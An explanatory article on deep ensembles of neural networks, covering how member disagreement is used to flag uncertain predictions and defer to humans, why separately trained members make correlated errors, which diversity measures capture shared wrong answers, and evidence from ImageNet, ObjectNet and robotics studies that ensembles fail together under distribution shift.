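# Correlated errors and diversity failures in deep ensembles

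## Deep ensembles and the use of disagreement as a warning

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that a developer trains separately on the same task and then runs on the same inputs. The developer can average the members' outputs, which usually gives a more accurate answer than a single network would, or compare them and treat disagreement as a warning. If three of five members find a fracture in an X-ray and two do not, somebody should probably look at the X-ray. There is no warning when all five make the same mistake, which happens most on inputs unlike the training data, where people most want a warning.

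### Training the members and combining their answers

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them slightly after each small batch of examples to lower the loss, a score of how badly the outputs fit the known answers. The recipe is everything the developer fixes before training: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network's layers), the loss, the optimizer (the procedure that changes the weights), any augmentation (altered copies of the examples, such as flipped images) and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each step). The seed is the random number that determines what the recipe does not fix, namely an ensemble member's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data.

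To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains the same network several times, commonly five, changing only the random seed. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, varied the initial weights and the data order separately and found that both make members differ, but that the initial weights have the larger effect. Members do not interact during training, so they can train in parallel, but an ensemble of M members needs M times the computation and storage of one network.

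In classification, each member gives every possible label a probability, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average:

p(y | x) = [p₁(y | x) + p₂(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)] / M

The ensemble averages its members' probabilities, so if three members give "fracture" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the ensemble's probability is 0.6. Disagreement is any measured difference between the members' outputs on the same input. A crude measure is whether they choose different labels. For members that predict a number, such as a pressure or a steering angle, the usual measure is the variance of their predictions.

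Ensembles of neural networks had already won contests for accuracy when three DeepMind researchers, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), proposed using them to estimate how far to trust a prediction. Their paper, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, was published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2017. The favoured approach at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over weights instead of one setting of them, and is slow and difficult to train. Their simpler method was to train about five ordinary networks from different random starts, with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, and average their predictions. Adding slightly perturbed training examples helped on some datasets. Every network was trained on all the data. Giving each network its own random resample, as was customary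 with earlier ensembles, made results worse in their experiments.

On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one network mislabelled 22.2% of the test images, five together 19.1% and ten together 18.7%. The predicted probabilities also improved. In a recent survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still describe deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty. They caution that the advantage over rival methods narrows once the individual networks' confidence matches their accuracy, and that other researchers have recovered much of the benefit with fewer computing resources.

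### Noise and ignorance

An averaged prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons. Suppose two ensemble members classify a scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7. If each gives both digits 50%, the average is 50–50 and the members agree. Perhaps the training data contained many such scrawls and half of them were sevens. If instead one member gives 100% to 1 and the other gives 100% to 7, the average is still 50–50, but the members disagree, evidently because the training data did not determine how to classify the digit.

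The 50–50 scrawl on which both members agree is a case of noise in the outcome itself, which the literature calls aleatoric uncertainty. More data of the same kind will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data could remove, and it is the part that disagreement is meant to measure. Entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, makes the split exact:

disagreement = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the members' own predictions

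The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both versions of the example. When both members predict 50–50, their average entropy is also 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. When the members are certain but opposed, each has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a disagreement score equal to this quantity multiplied by the number of members.

For numerical predictions, the total variance splits in the same way, into the average of the members' predicted variances and the variance between their predicted means. Leaving out the first term can make prediction intervals much too narrow. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained five networks to predict only the release year of songs, and used the spread between the predictions as the whole uncertainty. The resulting 80% intervals contained 20% of the true values.

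Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the line between noise and ignorance depends partly on the choice of model and input features. An outcome that appears random when a network receives only a patient's temperature may be quite predictable when the network also receives a blood test result.

### Why members should part ways on unfamiliar inputs

Fort and colleagues begin their account of epistemic uncertainty with the fact that, with finite data, many settings of the weights fit the observations equally well. Where training examples are dense, ensemble members make similar predictions because departing from the known answers raises the loss. Far from any example, their predictions barely affect the loss, so members can differ, and they would be expected to because they started from different weights. Disagreement should therefore be low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. In a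 toy problem with 20 noisy points along the curve y = x³, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that going from one network to five improved the uncertainty estimate most at values of x far from the points.

However, ensemble members that are free to differ may still agree. The procedure doesn't measure how far an input lies from the training data, and five runs of the same training recipe might well extrapolate in the same direction. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their own ensemble at NVIDIA in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, noting that highly correlated members produce narrow uncertainty around a prediction that may be wrong.

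Their data show this even on familiar inputs. The networks are surrogates, fast stand-ins for a slow physics simulation, and they predict the air pressure and friction over the surface of a car. The simulation always gives the same answer for the same car, so noise cannot explain the errors. If the five members' errors were independent and centred on zero, they would largely cancel, and the average prediction would typically miss by less than the spread between members. On cars of the kind the networks had trained on, the error of the average was about three times the spread (as a root-mean-square ratio), and intervals meant to cover 95% of the true values covered 68%. A good part of the error must therefore have been common to all five. Multiplying the spread by a constant corrected the coverage on further cars of the same kind, but it cannot change how the cars rank by uncertainty.

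### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or labels a system encounters in use and those in its training data. Disagreement among ensemble members detects some forms of shift better than others.

Tangsali and colleagues tested surrogates trained on 3,252 fastbacks, cars whose roof slopes down to the tail in one line. They kept the physics the same but gave the surrogates notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and estates, which have a long roof and a blunt rear. They then computed the chance that disagreement is higher on a randomly chosen new car than on a randomly chosen fastback, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The five-member ensemble reached 0.883 for estates and 0.562 for notchbacks. Missing the notchbacks did little harm, since the pressure error on them was only about 4% higher than on fastbacks. The estates are more worrying because disagreement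 rose by only 11% while the error rose by 35%. Disagreement that grows more slowly than the error is still useful for ranking cases, but it is misleading if someone reads it as the size of the likely error.

**The relation between input and label can change**, so that an input that looks ordinary has a different right answer than before. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Covid-19 had altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the alerts had become spurious (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*). *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients who triggered an alert from the same model rose from 9% three weeks before a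 hospital's first Covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after. The study did not measure accuracy, and part of the rise reflects sicker patients, since hospitals had cancelled elective surgery.

An ensemble would have trouble detecting a pure change of this kind, because its members are fixed once training ends and their disagreement depends only on the input. If a feverish patient's chart resembles thousands in the training data, every member gives the same answer as before, even if the fever is now more likely to have a different cause. In practice the inputs often change at the same time, as they did in 2020, and that part of the shift could still make members disagree.

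**Wholly new inputs.** Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. The networks could only answer 0 to 9, so every answer was wrong and the best possible result was low confidence. As the ensemble grew, its averaged probabilities generally spread out over the ten digits, much more than with the main rival method, which makes several predictions by randomly switching off parts of a single network. But the appendix of this founding paper shows that the members agreed strongly on the letter "I" and some versions of "J", because these look like a 1.

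### Handing the decision to a person

Deference means handing a decision to a human or another trusted party instead of acting on the model's answer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues already had this use in mind for ensembles, trusting the ensemble's answer when its confidence is above a chosen level and otherwise turning to a person or a simpler model.

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) uses disagreement to decide when a robot learning by imitation may act alone. Ten networks learn from an expert's actions, and at each moment all ten propose an action. The variance of the proposals is the system's "doubt", and the expert acts instead if doubt passes a threshold. During training, the expert also takes over when the average proposal is too far from the expert's own choice. The researchers compared the doubt rule with this distance rule on a simulated pendulum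 that the controller must keep upright, setting both rules to let the learner act alone in the same share of all possible states. The doubt rule let it act near states in the training data, while the distance rule let it act in scattered places where learner and expert happened to agree.

The safety case depends on two assumptions, which Menda and colleagues state explicitly. The first is that experts avoid danger, so states unlike those the expert visited are probably nearer to failure. The second is that variance between the networks tracks how unfamiliar a state is. This is the intuition described above, but here a safety mechanism depends on it.

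A robot that asks for help too often overloads its supervisor and slows the team, while one that asks too late risks an irreversible failure (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026, *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*). Some questions are unnecessary because the proposals differ in harmless ways, as when there are several good ways to grasp a cup (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026, *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*). *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) documents both mistakes in one driving simulator, where an uncertainty estimate stayed low before a safety violation and later triggered a call for help while the car was driving correctly.

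For a system that acts when its members agree and asks when they differ, there are four possible outcomes. (Where no answer has a majority, the label with the highest averaged probability can stand in for it.)

| Outcome | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agree and right | Acts | Correct action, no human effort |
| Agree and wrong | Acts | Error, with no warning |
| Disagree, majority right | Asks a person | A question that was not needed |
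| Disagree, majority wrong | Asks a person | A chance to prevent the error |

An error produces no warning only when the members agree on the wrong answer. A stricter threshold flags more inputs and will catch some errors on which the members differ slightly, but it cannot catch those on which their outputs coincide. The system's log doesn't reveal these errors afterwards either. If five networks read a letter "I" as a 1, the log entry is the same as for a real 1, and only someone who already has the right answers can tell the two apart.

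## What it means for errors to be correlated

Errors in an ensemble are correlated when its members are wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent. If five networks are each wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, all five are wrong together on 0.1⁵ of inputs, or 1 in 100,000. A system that acts only when all five agree would then almost never act on a mistake. Multiplying the error rates is valid only if an error by one network does not change the chance of an error by the next, and training the networks separately does not ensure this. About thirty years before deep ensembles became a way to estimate uncertainty, software engineers measured correlated errors and worked out why they occur.

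### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In N-version programming, an idea from 1978, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. Its advocates assumed that the programs would fail independently, so that three or five mediocre ones could make one very reliable system. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest has returned because language models have made extra versions cheap.

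Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same set for all of them might have removed the faults they shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests.

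The programs rarely failed. Six passed every test, the worst failed just under 1% of them, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They actually failed together on 1,255, including two tests that eight programs failed. The published counts also imply that when one program failed a test, another chosen at random had a 1.8% chance of failing it too, about 26 times the average failure rate.

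A shared education doesn't seem to explain this, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Some programmers remembered only one of the two ways in which three points can form a zero or straight angle. One program with this fault failed 231 tests and another failed 37, and all 37 were among the 231. But the same misconception can also lead to different failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 tests, but it made more than one program fail the same test only eight times.

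Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend beyond the one problem they used, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that, despite the correlated errors, majority voting among three programs from the experiment was on average ten times as reliable as a single program, although some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

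### The difficulty function

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why independently developed programs have correlated failures. The argument applies almost unchanged to neural networks. Let the difficulty function θ(x) be the probability, over random seeds, that a network trained by a given recipe gets input x wrong. If a developer trained a thousand networks, changing only the seed, and 300 of them misread a particular image of a handwritten digit, θ would be about 0.3 for that image.

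Now fix the input. The members of an ensemble are independent draws from the recipe, so each errs with probability θ(x) whatever the others do, and two members both err with probability θ(x)². At a single input there is no correlation at all. It appears when one averages over the inputs that the system meets:

P(both err) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs and Var the variance over inputs, and the second equality is the definition of variance. Multiplying the average error rates would give (E[θ])². Var(θ) is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input. So unless all inputs are equally hard, separately trained members make correlated errors. An error by one member is evidence that the input is hard, which raises the chance that the next member errs too.

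Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if the tosses were independent.

The correlation depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs, so a low average error rate does not prevent it. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical populations, a program fails on average 2 times in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A majority vote among five of these programs cuts the failure rate only about a hundredfold, but would cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold if their failures were independent. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, instead of the 5 that would be enough under independence.

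*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared repeated rough numerical estimates from the same language model. After subtracting the average error for the question and the run, the remaining errors correlated at between −0.010 and 0.032, which is practically zero. When only the average for the question was subtracted, the correlation reached 0.65 for one model, because its runs had used different versions of the prompt and answers from the same run shared the effects of theirs. Likewise, the errors of a deep ensemble's members are independent given the input only once everything the members have in common is fixed, down to the mislabelled examples in the training data.

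Littlewood and colleagues considered θ practically impossible to estimate for software, because doing so would take a great many separately written programs. θ is easier to estimate for networks, because a developer can retrain with new seeds and count the errors, though only on inputs whose right answer is known.

### A shared blind spot in numbers

Two training recipes can both produce networks that are wrong on 10% of inputs on average. With one recipe, the probability θ that a network is wrong is 0.1 on every input. With the other, every network is wrong on the same 5% of inputs, and θ is about 0.053 on each of the rest.

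| | Even difficulty | Shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| θ(x) | 0.1 on every input | 1 on 5% of inputs, about 0.053 elsewhere |
| One member errs | 10% | 10% |
| Two members both err | 1% | 5.3% |
| A second member errs, if the first has | 10% | 53% |
| Most of five members err | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| All five members err | 0.001% | 5% |

Nobody could distinguish the recipes by measuring a single network's accuracy. With five members, unanimous error is 5,000 times as common with the blind spot as without it, and adding members won't help because every member errs on blind-spot inputs with probability 1.

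In a real blind spot, θ may be less than 1. If θ is 0.9 on some inputs, all members of a five-network ensemble err on 59% of them, but all members of a fifty-network ensemble err on only 0.5%, so a large enough ensemble will usually contain at least one member that is right. But the majority vote gets worse on these inputs as the ensemble grows. Eckhardt and Lee show that as the number of versions increases, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 where θ is below one half and 0 where it is above. On an input with θ = 0.6, a single network is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of five 68%, and a very large ensemble nearly always.

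The averages in these formulas are over the inputs encountered in use. If the right answers stay the same, distribution shift changes how often each x appears but not θ(x). If the inputs in the blind spot grew from 5% to 30% of the total, all five members would err on 30% of inputs, even though the networks had not changed. A correlation measured on test data therefore depends on the mixture of inputs in that data as well as on the recipe.

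### Agreeing on the same wrong answer

Eckhardt and Lee did not distinguish between programs that give the same wrong output on an input and programs that fail on it in different ways. They had flight control in mind and assumed that nobody could take over in time. The distinction is crucial for a system that can ask a person, because members that make different mistakes disagree, and their disagreement signals an error.

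To take account of this, split θ by label. Let qₖ(x) be the probability that a network from the recipe gives x the label k, so that θ(x) is the sum of qₖ(x) over the wrong labels. Then, at input x,

P(all M members give the same wrong label) = sum of qₖ(x)ᴹ over the wrong labels k

Suppose there are ten labels and θ = 1. Five members always agree if their errors all fall on the same wrong label, but they agree only 9 × (1/9)⁵ of the time, or once in 6,561, if the errors are spread evenly over all nine wrong labels. A blind spot therefore produces no warning only when θ is high and the networks strongly favor one wrong label. With only two labels, the second condition always holds because there is only one wrong label.

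Different models can be drawn to the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a set of language models on multiple-choice questions and found that, on average, 87% of the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The models were not all trained the same way, so a shared training procedure alone can't explain their agreement.

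### Members from two recipes

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions made by different methods. If one member comes from recipe A and the other from recipe B, each recipe has its own difficulty function, and

P(both err) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike a variance, can be negative. It is negative when inputs that are hard for one recipe tend to be easy for the other. Suppose both recipes have a blind spot like the one in the table, but on different inputs. One member from each recipe will then both be wrong on the same input 0.78% of the time, which is below the 1% expected from independent errors and far below the 5.3% for two members of one recipe. If the blind spots cover the same inputs, the rate is 5.3% again, and mixing recipes does not reduce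 shared errors.

Negative covariance seems to be rare. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in another experiment that Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. In the study of numerical estimates, the average errors of two different language models on the same question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by methods less sensitive to extreme quantities. An ensemble can still benefit when the covariance is positive, as long as it is smaller than the variances. If two recipes are equally accurate, a mixed pair, with one member from each, errs together no more often than same-recipe pairs do on average. If one recipe is less accurate, it may err on so many more inputs that the mixed pair does worse than two members of the better recipe, even when the two recipes err on different inputs.

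A majority vote across different recipes can be less accurate than a vote among members from a single recipe, even when every member is equally accurate. Suppose 15% of inputs are hard and fall into three equal groups, and each of three recipes always fails on a different pair of groups. Each recipe then errs on 10% of inputs, but two of the three are wrong on each hard input, so the vote is wrong on all 15%. Three members from a single recipe would all fail on the same 10%, and so would their vote. The mixture is much better, though, if the system is supposed to ask for help when its members disagree. One of the three is right on each hard input, so they disagree on all of them, whereas members from a single recipe would make every error unanimously.

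### The variance of an average

For members that predict a number, correlation limits how much averaging can reduce the error. Suppose that each of M members has an error with mean zero and variance σ² over the inputs, and that any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average contains M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, each divided by M²:

Var(average error) = [Mσ² + M(M − 1)ρσ²] / M² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/M]

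Adding members shrinks (1 − ρ)/M towards zero but leaves ρ as it was, so the variance never falls below ρσ². Since M uncorrelated members would have an average with variance σ²/M, the actual ensemble is worth

effective ensemble size = M / [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

uncorrelated members. For positive ρ this can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 10 members | 100 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
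| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, going from 5 members to 100 adds the equivalent of about a third of an uncorrelated member. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.771. By the formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.18 uncorrelated forecasters. The true number is probably a little higher, because an unlikely event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the 0.771 includes that shared error. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At 0.2, three people would be equivalent to 2.1 uncorrelated forecasters.

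The same formula explains why the spread between members can be misleading. Each member's error has a shared part, which is the recipe's average error at that input, and an individual part, which varies with the seed. The correlation ρ is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared part, but the spread between members measures only the individual part. In the car simulations of Tangsali and colleagues, the five-member average missed by about three times the spread. If the errors follow this simple model, the shared variance was roughly nine times the individual variance, and ρ was about 0.9. Their ensemble of five would then have reduced error only as much as 1.1 independent networks.

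### What the usual measures miss

Researchers use several measures of diversity and shared error, which can rank the same ensembles in opposite orders. For example, three hypothetical ensembles each have two members and classify 100 inputs into three labels. Within each ensemble, the members are equally accurate and disagree on 20 inputs. In the first ensemble, the members are never wrong on the same input. In the second, they sometimes choose the same wrong label, and in the third, they sometimes choose different wrong labels for the same input.

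| Inputs on which | Separate | Identical | Clashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both members are right | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Only one member is right | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Both give the same wrong label | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Both are wrong with different labels | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The ensemble with identical mistakes makes ten errors without warning, and the other ensembles make no errors of this kind. To calculate the measures that depend on probabilities, suppose that each member always gives a probability of 0.9 to the label it chooses and 0.05 to each of the other two labels.

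| Measure | What it calculates | Separate | Identical | Clashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Share of inputs on which the labels differ | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | Entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy | 0.13 bits | 0.13 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Error inconsistency | Share of inputs on which exactly one member is right | 20% | 20% | 0% |
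| Cohen's kappa on errors | Overlap of errors beyond chance | −0.11 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Average wrong agreement | Share of inputs on which both give the same wrong label | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Jensen gap | Average member loss minus ensemble loss | 0.23 bits | 0.23 bits | 0 bits |

**Disagreement rate and Jensen–Shannon divergence** don't require correct answers, so a system can compute them while running. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the usual name for the disagreement score from the previous section. It also measures differences in confidence when the chosen labels are the same. Neither measure can distinguish the three ensembles.

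**Error inconsistency** comes from Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They chose it because the inputs that only one model gets right are the ones that averaging can turn into correct answers, if that model is confident enough. The measure doesn't distinguish inputs that both models get right from inputs that both get wrong, so the ensembles with separate and identical mistakes score the same. It also depends on accuracy. If their errors were independent, two models that are each right 76% of the time would have an inconsistency of 36%, while two that are each right 95% of the time would have 9.5%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues therefore mostly compared models within a narrow band of accuracy.

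**Cohen's kappa** corrects for accuracy. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from the social sciences to find out whether people and neural networks fail on the same images. They take the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, c_obs, and compare it with the share expected from independent errors at accuracies p₁ and p₂:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

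κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A kappa of 0 means the errors overlap as often as they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means they fall on exactly the same inputs. The correction for chance matters because two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 90.5% of inputs by chance. For two members trained with the same recipe, the expected values of these shares give κ = Var(θ) / (E[θ](1 − E[θ])), so kappa directly estimates how uneven the difficulty is. The recipe with the 5% blind spot has a kappa of 0.47.

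The −0.11 for separate mistakes is the lowest kappa possible when both members are right 90% of the time, even though it looks close to independence. Kappa also does not account for which wrong label a member chose, so the clashing ensemble gets the worst possible score even though all its errors would trigger a warning.

**Average wrong agreement** does use the labels. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, define it as the share of all pairwise comparisons between members in which both give the same wrong label. They argue that agreement on errors is a better guide to functional diversity than disagreement in general. This measure is the only one of the six in the table that singles out the ensemble with identical mistakes. However, it isn't corrected for accuracy, so it tends to rise simply because the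 members become less accurate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) deals with that by taking only the inputs on which both models err and measuring how often they give the same wrong answer. This share is 100% for the identical mistakes in the example and 0% for the clashing ones. The paper acknowledges that the measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are nearly right and good models may have reason to prefer them. CAPA, another measure for language models, also takes the models' probabilities into account.

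**The Jensen gap** measures what averaging gains. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, use it to split an ensemble's loss in two:

ensemble loss = average member loss − Jensen gap

For squared error, the gap equals the variance between the members' predictions. For the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label, the gap depends only on the probabilities the members give that label. The clashing members both give the right label 0.05, so their gap is zero even though their answers differ. A large gap also doesn't imply a good ensemble. Separate and identical mistakes produce the same gap, but the ensemble's loss is 0.34 bits for separate mistakes and 0.75 bits for identical ones, because the members that make identical mistakes are individually worse.

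Mistakes in the answer key also affect every measure that uses right answers. If a photograph of a wolf is labelled "dog", two networks that correctly answer "wolf" appear to share an error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, shared at least as many errors as the models' own answers. The researchers argued that label noise was an unlikely cause, because the difference between probes and answers was largest on a dataset with almost no labelling errors and reversed on the noisiest one.

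Most of these measures compare members two at a time, and averages over pairs can hide what the whole ensemble does. With only two labels, for example, the recipe with the 5% blind spot has the same average error, disagreement rate, average wrong agreement and kappa as a recipe where θ is 0.53 on 19% of inputs and zero elsewhere. The two differ only in the share of inputs on which all five members give the same wrong label, which is 5% with the blind spot and 0.8% without it. Eckhardt and Lee doubted for a similar reason that a single correlation coefficient could describe coincident failures.

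## Evidence that networks agree on wrong answers under distribution shift

Networks that differ only in their random seed disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, but they also give the same wrong answer more often. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, report enough figures to bound how often networks share a wrong answer. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They then tested the copies on ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing 113 of ImageNet's object types in more varied settings and positions.

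### Two networks, one wrong label

Two copies agreed on 49.1% of the ObjectNet images. Each copy was right on only 25.9%, so they cannot both have been right on more than that, and on at least 23.2% of the images they must have agreed on a wrong label. In general, if e is the error rate of one network and d is the share of inputs on which two networks disagree, then

share of inputs with the same wrong label ≥ e − d

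The share is at this minimum if the two networks are wrong on exactly the same inputs. It reaches its maximum, e − d/2, if one of them is right whenever they disagree. The actual share is presumably somewhere in between.

| | ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| One network is right | 75.9% | 25.9% |
| Two networks disagree | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| Both give the same wrong label | 8% to 16% | 23% to 49% |
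| Wrong answers among those on which they agree | 10% to 19% | 47% to 99% |

A system that acted whenever two copies agreed would therefore be wrong in at least 47% of its actions on ObjectNet. As a share of one network's errors, though, the minimum number of shared mistakes is about a third on both sets. The large increase in errors may therefore be enough to explain the result, even if the shift didn't make the networks more alike in how they err.

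Part of the rise in disagreement comes from the choice of objects. On ImageNet photographs of the same 113 kinds of objects, two copies already disagreed 24.5% of the time, so disagreement roughly doubled under the shift. These figures are for pairs; five copies would all give the same wrong label less often than two.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with 30 copies of a larger network, all starting from the same weights, pretrained on a much bigger collection of images. Each copy was right on 52.0% of ObjectNet, twice as often as a ResNet-50, but two copies disagreed on only 25.3% of the images. Two copies therefore gave the same wrong label to at least 22.7% of the images, almost the same minimum as before.

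D'Amour and colleagues themselves emphasize how much the seeds differ. They call a recipe underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They argue that this is a separate problem from a defect that the training data impose on every network. The accuracy of the 50 copies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet images and 2.4 points on images that had been heavily pixelated artificially. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images hardly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

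These differences are real, but they are small beside the loss that all the copies have in common. Pixelation lowered the average accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7%, so even a copy two standard deviations better than average got three quarters of the images wrong. Seeds can diverge under shift and still share most of the damage. (Accuracy alone does not reveal whether the copies chose the same wrong labels.)

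Networks with different architectures can still make errors on the same images. Geirhos and colleagues tested 16 convolutional networks of different designs, all trained on ImageNet, on line drawings, silhouettes, and photographs that carried the texture of a different image. Ten people saw the same images for a fifth of a second each, and both networks and people chose among 16 categories. In all three experiments, the networks' errors overlapped more than the people's did.

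Cohen's kappa measures how much two classifiers' errors overlap beyond chance. On the pictures with conflicting textures, it was 0.711 between a ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. It averaged 0.331 between people and was only 0.068 between the ResNet-50 and people. For two classifiers that are each wrong half the time, these values mean that the second is wrong on 86%, 67% and 53% of the first one's errors, respectively, compared with 50% if their errors were independent. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between an 18-layer and a 121-layer network from different families, on 160 line drawings.

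Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ensembles of such networks may be less effective than one would like. But kappa counts errors as coinciding even when the wrong labels differ, so some of these errors may have been disagreements that an ensemble would reveal. People's mistakes on these pictures were nearly independent of the network's, which is useful for a system that can ask a person.

### Why researchers trusted ensembles under shift

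Much of the confidence in deep ensembles goes back to *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), in which Ovadia, Nado and colleagues compared ensembles of ten networks with several methods that were Bayesian or needed less computation. They tested the methods on images, news articles and advertising clicks, and distorted the images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. They measured accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A network that is 90% confident on a group of images and right on 70% of them has a calibration error of 20 points on that group.

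Ensembles had the highest accuracy on the distorted images and, at strong distortion, the lowest calibration error. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or strong distortion, so size alone did not explain the ensembles' advantage. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of an ensemble of fifty. A common remedy that takes less computation, rescaling a network's confidence after training using ordinary data, worked well on such data but failed as the distortion grew.

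The same study found that uncertainty estimates got worse as shift increased for every method, including ensembles. Ensembles were also overconfident, but less so than the alternatives. Ovadia and colleagues did not count how often all the members of an ensemble made the same mistake.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) followed the same protocol with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At the strongest level of distortion, the accuracy of a deep ensemble, the best method in the comparison, fell from 95.2% to 57.5%. The ensemble's calibration error rose from 0.7 to 20.6 points, while a single network's rose from 3.4 to 32.3. If the ensemble's error was all overconfidence, as is usual for such networks, its average confidence was about 78% when its accuracy was 57.5%.

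Artificial distortions may not resemble the shifts that occur in use, so *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used WILDS, a benchmark of shifts from real applications, such as wildlife photographs from cameras in new places and satellite images from different years. Ensembles of convolutional networks were much more accurate and much better calibrated than single networks. On two text tasks with a pretrained language model, ensembles brought no benefit.

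Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the text models failed to diversify because all members started from the same pretrained weights. That can't be the whole explanation, since their image classifiers also started from shared weights and did benefit from ensembling. They trained networks from scratch on only one of the six WILDS tasks, estimating household wealth from satellite images of Africa. On that task, the ensembles were better calibrated, but the differences in accuracy were too noisy to be significant.

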